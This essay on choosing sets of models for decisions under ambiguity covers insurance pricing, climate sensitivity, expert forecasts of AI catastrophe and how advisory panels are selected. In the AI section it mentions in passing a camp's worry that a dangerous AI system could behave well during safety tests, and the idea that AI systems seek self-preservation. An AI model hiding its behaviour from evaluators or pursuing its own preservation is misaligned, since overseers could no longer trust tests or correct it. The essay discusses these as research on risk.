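*Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley 2024) argues that most theories of ambiguity take the size of the set as given, although nobody can make a reasonable decision without settling it. Most of the theories don't specify whether the size should reflect the evidence or the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity. This matters to an insurer that has to set a price, though it may not matter to someone looking for axioms for a rule. If the insurer includes every candidate model, maxmin may recommend premiums that nobody would pay, but if it keeps only models above some standard of reliability, it needs a reason for choosing that standard.

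Bradley sees every choice of set as a compromise. A small set gives precise estimates, which, if right, help the insurer choose the most profitable policy. A large set leads to decisions with acceptable results under more of the possibilities. Giving the decision maker a single fixed set settles this compromise without showing them the alternatives.

In his proposal, the insurer chooses two numbers: κ, the highest probability of ruin it will accept, and γ, the confidence it requires. Let Π be the smallest set of distributions that gives confidence γ. The insurer then holds the smallest amount of capital *x* for which

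P(losses > *x*) ≤ κ for every *P* in Π.

For a new contract, it charges at least the highest value of

μ + ισ

over the same set, where μ is the expected loss on the contract, σ is its standard deviation, and ι is an extra charge per unit of risk. Suppose the best estimates of losses are the same for hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Pakistan, but the evidence about the earthquakes is weaker. The insurer then needs a larger set for the earthquakes and charges more to cover them.

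Bradley also shows how insurers could benefit from requiring different levels of confidence. In his example, an insurer that considers three estimates of its losses needs about $10 million to keep its probability of ruin below 0.2 per cent. A reinsurer, which sells insurance to insurers, might rely on just one of these estimates and so need only $8 million. It could then take over part of the risk at a lower cost.

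For simplicity, Bradley keeps γ constant in these formulas, so the insurer still uses the same level of confidence whatever the stakes. It must now state that level openly, which is an improvement. He assigns the confidence ranking to scientists. The decision maker chooses γ, which should reflect the decision maker's aims and values.

### Who ranks the models?

The IPCC already does something similar to what Bradley wants scientists to do. It grades its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to the amount of evidence and how well that evidence agrees. In its fifth assessment report, it had medium confidence that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to exceed 6°C, meaning a probability of at most 10 per cent.

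Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, construct nested sets that are consistent with the IPCC's findings on climate sensitivity. In their illustration, the probability of exceeding 6°C is at most 10 per cent with medium confidence but could be 20 per cent with high confidence. A planner with a lot at stake would need the second figure. Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC gave probabilities for the same outcome at two confidence levels, and they recommend that it do so. They also acknowledge that "high confidence" may mean different things to different groups of authors, and that scientists and policymakers would have to develop a common scale.

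Where there is no such assessment, Roussos and colleagues suggest several ways to build the sets. Analysts who trust a ranking of the models can use it. Those who know only which model is best can start with it and add the others in order of how close their predictions are to its own. Those who can't identify a best model can start from the average. To the objection that averages often predict better than single models, Roussos and colleagues reply that the insurer can start from an average and still use a wider range when the stakes are higher.

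Ordering models by distance is a poor substitute for evidence. D would come last in the regulator's ranking only because its forecast differs most from the others. Roussos and colleagues accept that distance may be unrelated to a model's quality, and they call how to construct the sets the main open research question for the approach.

Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposes that experts rank the models' estimates directly, because they may trust a model in general but doubt its answer to a particular question. His example is the new Italian seismic hazard map, which uses eleven models. The two that experts rated highest predict about 4.75 and 6.1 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4.5, while the weighted average of all eleven is 5.7. Zanetti suggests a ranking with two centres, so that experts don't have to express confidence in intermediate values that neither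 model supports.

This describes the disagreement better than an average does, but it makes no difference to maxmin, which uses only the extremes. Another drawback of ranking the estimates directly is that experts could place D in the outermost set because they find its conclusion implausible, whereas Cooke's calibration test does not use an expert's answer to the policy question.

### Where does the largest set end?

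If nobody has proposed D, the regulator's largest set contains only A, B and C, and the regulator permits the activity however high the stakes. Anyone using nested sets therefore still has to decide which models to consider at all. In the Italian study, models had to pass a test of consistency with earthquake records before any ranking by confidence, so even the largest set could contain only models that passed.

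Roussos and colleagues partly answer this question by asking decision makers to judge confidence by one standard across all their decisions, so that the widest set available doesn't automatically count as high confidence. They discuss David Stainforth and colleagues' view that climate models establish only a range of outcomes that nobody can rule out. On that view, even the full range of model results deserves low confidence, and a high-stakes decision needs a wider range. In the extreme case, the range for a probability would run from 0 to 1.

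This would stop the regulator from mistaking a narrow collection of models for a complete one, but it doesn't determine how much wider the set should be. If the accident probability could be anything up to 100 per cent, the regulator always restricts, whatever A, B and C imply. If restricting could be just as harmful, maxmin gives no reason to choose either option.

### Who grades the stakes?

Suppose that, according to D, even a trial could cause a disaster with a loss of 5,000, but that this disaster is impossible according to A, B and C. If the regulator grades the stakes using only A, B and C, the worst outcome is a loss of 100, so it leaves D out and permits the trial. If it also uses D, the worst outcome is a loss of 5,000, so D enters the set and may change the advice. The regulator therefore has to decide whether to take D seriously before it can apply the rule that is supposed to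 make that decision.

Hill's definition avoids the circularity in most cases because it excludes an outcome from the stakes only if the outcome occurs in circumstances that make no difference to any of the decision maker's choices. A disaster that only D allows would therefore normally count, as long as D is somewhere in the ranking. Even if the regulator includes D only in its largest set, D's forecast of disaster can raise the stakes enough to select that set, whereas a model outside the ranking can't raise the stakes.

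Hill presents the worst outcome as one reasonable measure of stakes among others. His *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016) develops a class of models with different measures. In these models, a person has no settled preference when her confidence is too low for the stakes. The regulator could then at least report that its evidence doesn't settle the matter, but it would still have to act.

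Bradley and colleagues regard stakes and cautiousness as questions of value, which the people affected by a decision, not scientists, should answer. They concede that this is difficult for climate policy, because those people live in different countries and at different times. The division between facts and values also breaks down when experts disagree about which outcomes are possible. Van der Ploeg and Rezai's deniers and scientists could agree about how bad 7°C of warming would be and still disagree about whether emissions could cause it.

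In reply to a related worry about arbitrariness, Roussos and colleagues treat cautiousness as a stable attitude that applies to many decisions. They suggest deciding how cautious to be through public debate or, for an insurer, company policy. A regulator that published its function *K* in advance would find it harder to choose a threshold that suited the policy it already preferred. But it could still grade the stakes as low, so it would also need rules for grading them.

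A developer could also exploit the rule by splitting a large project into small ones. If it applied separately for each of a hundred trials, the regulator would use A, B and C every time and approve them all, although it would reject them as a single project. Hill defends the dependence on stakes against a similar objection, that it would lead people to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. He shows that people can avoid such losses without offering the same odds at all stakes, and argues that it is reasonable to accept odds for $1 that one would refuse for $1 million. This defence doesn't prevent a developer from splitting a project. Bradley's insurer is better protected because it calculates its capital for all its contracts together. The regulator could likewise count the trials it had already approved when grading the stakes of a new one. With its limit of 1,000, it would then approve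 ten trials and refuse the eleventh.

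## Which AI risk worldviews could count as models, and how much does the choice matter?

A regulator that widens its set of models as the stakes rise would need its widest set for the claim that AI could end human life. Experts' probabilities for such a catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Much of the disagreement is between camps whose forecasts follow from shared background assumptions, so the regulator could try treating each camp as a model.

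### What a camp has to supply

Suppose the government can either leave AI developers alone or make them pass safety tests before releasing a system. A decision rule needs each camp's probability of catastrophe under each policy, and the camps must all define "catastrophe" the same way. Hardly any published forecast meets both conditions.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 with two endings. If the leading American company keeps racing, its AI eventually wipes out humanity, and if the company slows down, people survive. The endings connect outcomes to a decision, but applying a decision rule would also require the probability of each ending after each decision. The group's forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities are about timing rather than risk.

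A group that expects advanced AI sooner doesn't necessarily think catastrophe is more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected this by 2028. Yet in the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe than experts did.

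The institute asks people for probabilities of catastrophe, but it rarely specifies a policy for them to assume. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends asking how forecasts would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. *New paper: Prioritizing risks from AI* reports estimates from a recent survey of 272 experts for one option, a future of business as usual. A decision rule needs matching estimates for the other options.

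Definitions of catastrophe vary even more. Ezra Karger, co-author of the 2022 tournament, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, and that extinction was a separate question. AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent and of extinction at 3 per cent, while superforecasters put them at 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Comparing the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe with the experts' figure for extinction would make the two groups seem to almost agree.

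In the survey of 272 experts, a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level within five years. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people, so the survey's estimates can't go into the same set as the tournament's.

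The definition can even change which group looks more worried. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70 per cent, and the median expert put it at 62 per cent.

### Who the panels asked, and what they estimated

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, before ChatGPT appeared. Its 89 experts and 80 superforecasters tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median forecast of 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts' median reflects the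 forecasts of people willing to spend months on the subject.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to examine the disagreement about AI more closely. Its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes a "concerned" group consisting only of experts and a sceptical group consisting mostly of superforecasters. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

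The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the medians show how far apart two informed groups can be, but not how many experts hold each view. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds, and expected one of the best to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. A government can't count on near-term evidence to merge the two camps.

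The sceptics and the concerned disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The institute's median forecasts for severe harm from AI over that period were 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the concerned, though "severe harm" included very low human well-being as well as extinction.

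The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. It has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In May and June 2026 they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

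| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These conditional estimates are more useful than a single figure, but an analyst who wants to combine them needs a probability for each scenario. In LEAP's first survey, respondents predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the result as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the mistake. The predicted share can differ greatly from the probability of the scenario. For example, someone who was 60 per cent sure of slow progress might expect nearly everyone on the panel to choose "slow".

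In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much wider population: researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 15 per cent of those it contacted took part, 2,778 in all. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A journal has since published the results.

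One version of the question was about future AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another was about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. Inability to control AI is only one way that AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Different people answered each version, but a twofold difference from wording alone is a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys.

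| Study | Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts; superforecasters | extinction by 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | concerned; sceptical | extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | authors of AI papers | extinction or permanent loss of power, usually with no date | 5% or 10% |
| LEAP, 2026 | experts | over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

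### Do members of a camp think independently?

Model dependence is as much a problem here as in climate science. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control or as an agent that may escape control. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Those least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned.

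This could mean that the arguments persuade people who read them, or that people who are already worried read more about the subject. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the concerned experts share a body of arguments, and an error in those arguments would affect many of their forecasts at once.

They also share meeting places. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its priorities, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters earned their title on questions about politics and economics that resolved within months or a few years. People who expect the world to change slowly do well on such questions. If that expectation misleads the superforecasters about AI, it probably misleads most of them in the same direction.

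The surveys have overlapping backers too. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 for an expert panel, from the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI. The economist Danial Lashkari collected complaints about the AI Impacts survey in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, prepared for a 2025 economics conference. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that people from the existential-risk movement had funded, worded and analysed the survey, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, thought many of its questions presupposed that movement's perspective.

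This affects which questions people answer and which groups appear in the literature as camps, much as public code helped one family of climate models to grow. It doesn't show that the answers are wrong, and a funder that worries about AI has an obvious reason to pay for forecasts about it. No published study seems to have traced common influences among AI experts as thoroughly as Kuma and colleagues traced climate code, so an analyst who wants to count independent views has only rough clues.

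### The break-even cost of a policy

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a new policy, and count the loss from the catastrophe as 1. A policy removes a fraction *r* of the probability and costs *k*, measured in the same units. The expected loss is *p* without the policy and

(1 − *r*)*p* + *k*

with it. Under any one model, the policy is worth adopting if *k* is below *rp*. Both options look worst under the model with the highest *p*, so maxmin adopts the policy if *k* is below *r* times the highest probability in the set. Equal weighting uses the mean probability instead.

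The next table uses the medians from the adversarial collaboration, 20 and 0.12 per cent, and assumes a policy that removes a tenth of the risk. Each cell gives the highest cost worth paying, as a percentage of the loss from the catastrophe.

| Groups in the set | Maxmin | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Concerned only | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Sceptical only | 0.012% | 0.012% |

Leaving out the sceptics doesn't change the limit on a policy's cost under maxmin, but doubles it under equal weights. Leaving out the concerned group divides the limit by 167 under maxmin and by 84 under equal weights. Under maxmin, including the concerned group therefore changes the decision on every policy that costs between 0.012 and 2 per cent of the loss. Equal weighting is hardly less sensitive to leaving that group out.

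With only these two models, minimax regret gives the same limit as equal weighting. Adopting the policy causes the most regret if the sceptics are right, and rejecting it causes the most if the concerned group is right. These two regrets are equal when *k* is *r* times the midpoint of the probabilities. The smooth rule gives a limit between 1 and 2 per cent, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity.

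Lashkari's slides discuss a paper by the economist Charles Jones and use a value of $10 million per American life. If the catastrophe kills everyone, the maxmin limit with both groups in the set is $200,000 per person, more than two years of economic output per head. No government could spend that much, and the $10 million value isn't reliable for a risk of 20 per cent, because economists estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. But the sceptics' limit is $1,200 per person, or about $400 billion for the United States. Even a government that trusted only the sceptics would have reason to fund a fairly expensive policy if the policy removed a tenth of the risk.

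A median also hides the most extreme members of each camp. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists individual estimates from 0 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. If the set contained individuals instead of camps, the maxmin limit for the same policy would be close to 10 per cent of the loss, five times the limit with the concerned group's median. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which a set of best guesses leaves out.

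Adding two more superforecaster panels with the sceptics' median would halve the limit under equal weights but leave the maxmin limit unchanged.

### How the camps expect the policy to work

So far both camps have agreed on *r*. Suppose a third group thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent but that safety tests would not reduce it, because a dangerous system could behave well during the tests, so its *r* is zero. The worst-case expected loss is now 20 per cent without the policy and 20 per cent plus *k* with it. Maxmin therefore rejects the policy at any positive cost.

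The third group is as worried as the concerned group, yet adding it to the set reverses the maxmin advice. Under equal weights the limit falls only from 1 to about 0.67 per cent, and under minimax regret it stays at about 1 per cent, because adopting a useless policy wastes only its cost. A panel that publishes probabilities of catastrophe without asking how far each policy would reduce them therefore omits information that can change the maxmin advice.

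A camp might also think the policy is harmful in itself, for example because testing rules would drive small companies out of the market or delay medical advances. If the sceptics held this view, maxmin would reject the policy only when its total loss under their model exceeded 20 per cent, the worst-case loss from doing nothing. Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that AI may raise problems of real uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities, but warns against removing the worst case when doing so would be very costly or would also remove the chance of a "miracle". That warning could affect a maxmin decision only if the set included a model in which the policy forgoes large benefits.

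### Experts who decline to give a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and they find no class of events similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate it from well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

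That leaves personal judgement. A forecaster who is good at ordinary questions may be bad at estimating very rare events, and scoring can't reveal this because forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent will nearly always look equally good. Judgements also varied widely in the 2022 tournament, where the upper quartile of AI experts and the lower quartile of superforecasters still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of discussion.

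This is a good argument against relying on any one estimate, and it is close to Heal and Millner's reason for keeping several climate models instead of averaging them. It is a weaker argument against using a set, since a set is meant to represent disagreement. But it does raise a problem for deciding who enters the set, because people who think the numbers are meaningless can't join if every member must supply one.

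Leaving out Narayanan and Kapoor would matter, because they have a developed view. Their *AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of AI into invention, products, early adoption and adaptation by the rest of society. They expect the later stages to take decades, as they did for electricity, which gives institutions time to respond. They favour policies that make society more resilient, and argue that trying to restrict AI to a few trusted developers could make matters worse. They therefore offer more than most forecasters on how policies would change the outcome, which is one of the two requirements.

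The effect of leaving out people who refuse to give numbers depends on the decision rule. If an analyst assigned them the sceptics' 0.12 per cent and added them as a third group, the mean probability would fall from 10 to 6.7 per cent. Requiring numbers therefore biases an average upwards if those who refuse are mostly unworried, which seems likely, though nobody has measured it. Maxmin would give the same advice with or without them, unless their model also included serious harm from the policy.

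A standard reply is that a government can't avoid weighting the possibilities, because any decision implies a weighting. If a policy would remove a tenth of the risk and costs 1 per cent of the potential loss, a government that rejects it is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 10 per cent. The reply is right about the consequences of the choice, but it doesn't show that the government has a definite probability in mind. A follower of Bewley might reject the policy just because the models disagree and doing nothing is the default.

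Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal implicitly weights the models. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. If *p* is zero, a policy passes this test only if its other benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Better computer security might pass, but a burdensome measure that is useful only against extinction could not. The model with the lowest probability is therefore enough to rule out such measures. A critic could make the opposite demand, that leaving developers alone should be acceptable even if the risk is high, and the unreliability of the estimates gives no reason to prefer either demand.

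### Asking for evidence instead of probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to include people who object to giving a single number. He asks an expert how certain she is that a catastrophe will happen and how certain she is that it won't, and counts the remainder as ignorance. Her "belief" in the catastrophe is the first figure, and its "plausibility" is that figure plus the ignorance. For example, someone who has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, has a belief of 1/6 in rolling a star and a plausibility of 4/6.

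Lohn uses this to show that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration might disagree less than it seems. He gives their probabilities as 25 and 0.1 per cent, which appear to be their medians before the discussions. He treats a probability as the certainty in favour divided by the total certainty for and against:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
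| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

With these invented answers, the groups see equally little direct evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much there is against one. The participants never answered Lohn's questions, so this is only a possibility. The study also found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which suggests they would claim more evidence for a catastrophe than the sceptics would.

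Under maxmin, this method can make a sceptical expert the most alarming member of the set. Suppose an expert who distrusts all the estimates says she has no evidence for a catastrophe, 10 per cent certainty against one, and 90 per cent ignorance. If the government reads her answers as a range of probabilities, it runs from 0 to 90 per cent, and maxmin uses 90, even though she thought she was urging restraint. Lohn acknowledges that high ignorance could produce alarming plausibilities and lead to more aggressive policy.

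He also describes several ways to combine experts, and the choice has large effects. These are the results for the concerned and sceptical medians of 20 and 0.12 per cent, assuming that neither group admits any ignorance:

| Method | Combined probability | Highest cost worth paying for removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.7% | 0.17% |
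| Dempster's rule | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, and Lohn recommends it for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. Dempster's rule is for independent evidence. It gives a lower probability than either group because it treats the concerned group's 20 per cent as 80 per cent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, and adds this to the sceptics' case. The concerned group can't have meant that, and the groups have mostly read the same arguments, so the last row misapplies the rule. A variant, Yager's rule, treats the conflict between the groups as ignorance. It gives a range from 0.02 to 20 per cent, which under maxmin is practically the same as keeping both groups in the set.

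### Little work applies ambiguity models to AI risk

Economists have written a good deal about AI catastrophe, but mostly in terms of expected value. For example, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build AI as capable as humans and show that in large markets they may race even if success has a negative expected value. *The Economics of p(doom)* works through scenarios that match experts' guesses but does not predict which will occur.

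Lashkari comes closest to using economists' rules for ambiguity. On one slide, he asks whether Jones's model should allow for ambiguity aversion and writes out the maxmin version, in which the decision maker chooses the action that does best when the probability of catastrophe takes its worst value in a set Π. His formula lets that probability depend on the action, as it should. He doesn't solve the problem or say what belongs in Π. No published study seems to have applied maxmin, the smooth rule or minimax regret to the camps' forecasts and tested which members of the set are decisive.

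Some policy researchers work with scenarios instead. *Dark Speculation* (2025) combines scenario-writing with the methods insurers use to price unfamiliar risks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests robust decision making, a method for comparing plans across many scenarios without first requiring agreement on their probabilities. The paper advises governments to favour emergency capabilities that are valuable in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones.

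The second of these criteria resembles the break-even calculation with a low *k*, and it would often approve a policy whichever camp is right. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk and costs less than 0.012 per cent of the loss passes under both groups' medians, so the dispute need not be settled first. For anything more expensive, the choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of camps. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that the only new thing governments need is a broad and representative set of scenarios, and warns that without an explicit process they may plan for a narrow or biased range of futures. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration show how much that range can vary depending on who is invited.

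## Who should decide which views are admitted?

A study of disagreement can invite people because they disagree, but a government that acts on experts' forecasts needs a reason for its choice that the losing side could also accept. Analysts often choose the experts or models themselves, as DeCanio and colleagues did when they picked six climate models. In other cases a minister, a scientific body or an assembly of governments has chosen.

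### Five scientists chosen by a minister

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers who question prevailing climate science and policy, and they wrote a report on the effects of greenhouse gases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), he did this shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment. The five researchers, called the Climate Working Group, concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. More than 85 scientists and other experts published a 459-page rebuttal.

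The group accepted that carbon dioxide causes warming, unlike van der Ploeg and Rezai's deniers. Decision theory allows the group's view to enter a prior set as a model with low damages. The objection is that the government added this view while dismissing the people most likely to supply other views.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had an immediate use for the report in its effort to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", which holds that greenhouse gases threaten public health and is the legal basis for much of US climate policy. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) counts 22 citations of the report in the EPA's proposal. The fund, a campaign group that sued over the report, also quotes emails that the government had to disclose. In one, an Energy Department official told the working group's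 five members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the finding.

McKitrick, one of the five, gives a different account in *How A Highly Politicized “Follow The Science” Crowd Is Using Litigation*. He writes that the group demanded and received complete editorial independence, and that its members never met the EPA team working on the repeal. Both accounts could be true, because a minister who has chosen five people with known views has little need to edit what they write.

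### What the law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise the US government to have members who are "fairly balanced" in their points of view, to hold open meetings, and to give the public access to their records. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the Climate Working Group met none of these conditions. Records later showed that it had met in secret at least 18 times.

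The government replied that the Act exempts groups that merely exchange facts or information with officials. Judge Young rejected this defence in *Order* (2025). He noted that Wright himself had invited the members, and that their recommendation to weigh the benefits of carbon dioxide as well as its risks amounted to policy advice. But he refused to issue an immediate injunction, partly because opponents could still challenge any final rule that relied on the report.

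In January 2026 Young ruled that the violations were "established as a matter of law", but nobody had defended the panel's balance in court. *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* quotes him as writing that the government had ignored the alleged violations and argued only that the case was moot because the group no longer existed. He therefore didn't have to describe what a balanced panel would look like. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he considered the injury remedied once the government had disclosed its records. The Energy Department could keep the report online and continue to use it.

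Judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce balance. In 1989 three appeals judges in Washington heard a complaint that a federal committee on food safety had no consumer advocates. One thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought the Act gave courts no usable standard, and the third dissented. In a brief in the climate case, the Environmental Defense Fund distinguishes the complaint that officials skipped the procedure for choosing a balanced committee from the complaint that the committee was unbalanced. A court can check the first from records, but someone has to decide which views should be represented to settle the second.

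When the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it wrote in a footnote that it "is not relying" on the report "for any aspect of this final action", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*. The agency was in effect claiming that the five scientists were not a decisive member of its set. It could claim this because, as EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains, the repeal rests on a reading of the Clean Air Act, and changing the set of climate models would not affect an argument about what a statute means.

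The public had some influence on this retreat. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, report that critics filled the EPA's public record with objections. The most powerful came from the National Academies, which advise the government on science and concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. Environmentalists warned that the agency could lose in court if it ignored the objections. Public comment didn't prevent the repeal, but it can therefore put an omitted view before a decision maker, at least when a judge may later ask how the agency responded to it.

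### How the IPCC chooses its authors

The IPCC divides the choice between governments and scientists. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. Each working group's bureau, made up of scientists elected by the member governments, selects authors from the nominees. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the bureaus selected 664 people from 3,771 nominees. Under the IPCC's rules, the bureaus should aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of regions, a balance of men and women, and some authors new to the IPCC.

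McKitrick objects that this selection happens in private, which is a reasonable objection. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC at the request of the IPCC and the UN, and recommended formal criteria for choosing authors. McKitrick also thinks his own group was more open because it planned to publish comments on its draft before replying to them. Publishing comments is a reasonable way to get criticism of a finished draft, but it didn't let anyone propose a sixth member.

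The IPCC's rules treat choosing people separately from choosing views. Authors have to record scientifically valid positions that they can't reconcile with the consensus, even if nobody on the team holds them. A prior set also needs to be chosen by view, since a scientist who attends every meeting may contribute nothing that the others haven't already supplied. An absent scientist's model can still be included if an author describes it well enough for an analyst to calculate what it implies.

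A government can keep out its own dissenting scientists by not nominating them, though observer organisations can also make nominations. When the US federal government stopped taking part in 2025, a group of American universities arranged for scientists to be nominated through the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society with observer status.

### Two international panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report began after a summit of governments in Britain in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI. About thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers decided what the report would contain. Senior advisers to the first full edition, in January 2025, included Arvind Narayanan, who thinks probabilities of AI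 catastrophe shouldn't guide policy, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are far more worried.

The writers dealt with disagreement by describing it. They wrote that some experts found it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. This gives people who refuse to state numbers a place in the set. But an analyst who wanted to apply maxmin would have to turn "likely" into a probability, and her choice could determine the result.

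The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more elaborate selection process. Capital FM's *UN chief submits list of individuals for AI scientific panel* (2026) reports that an open call drew more than 2,600 applications for 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 of them to the General Assembly, which appointed them all for three years. Members serve as individuals and do not represent a government or employer. The resolution that created the panel allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest.

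The UN General Assembly approved the AI panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against them and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Choosing 40 different people wouldn't have resolved that objection, because it concerns who has authority over AI. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees a tension in the panel's design. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

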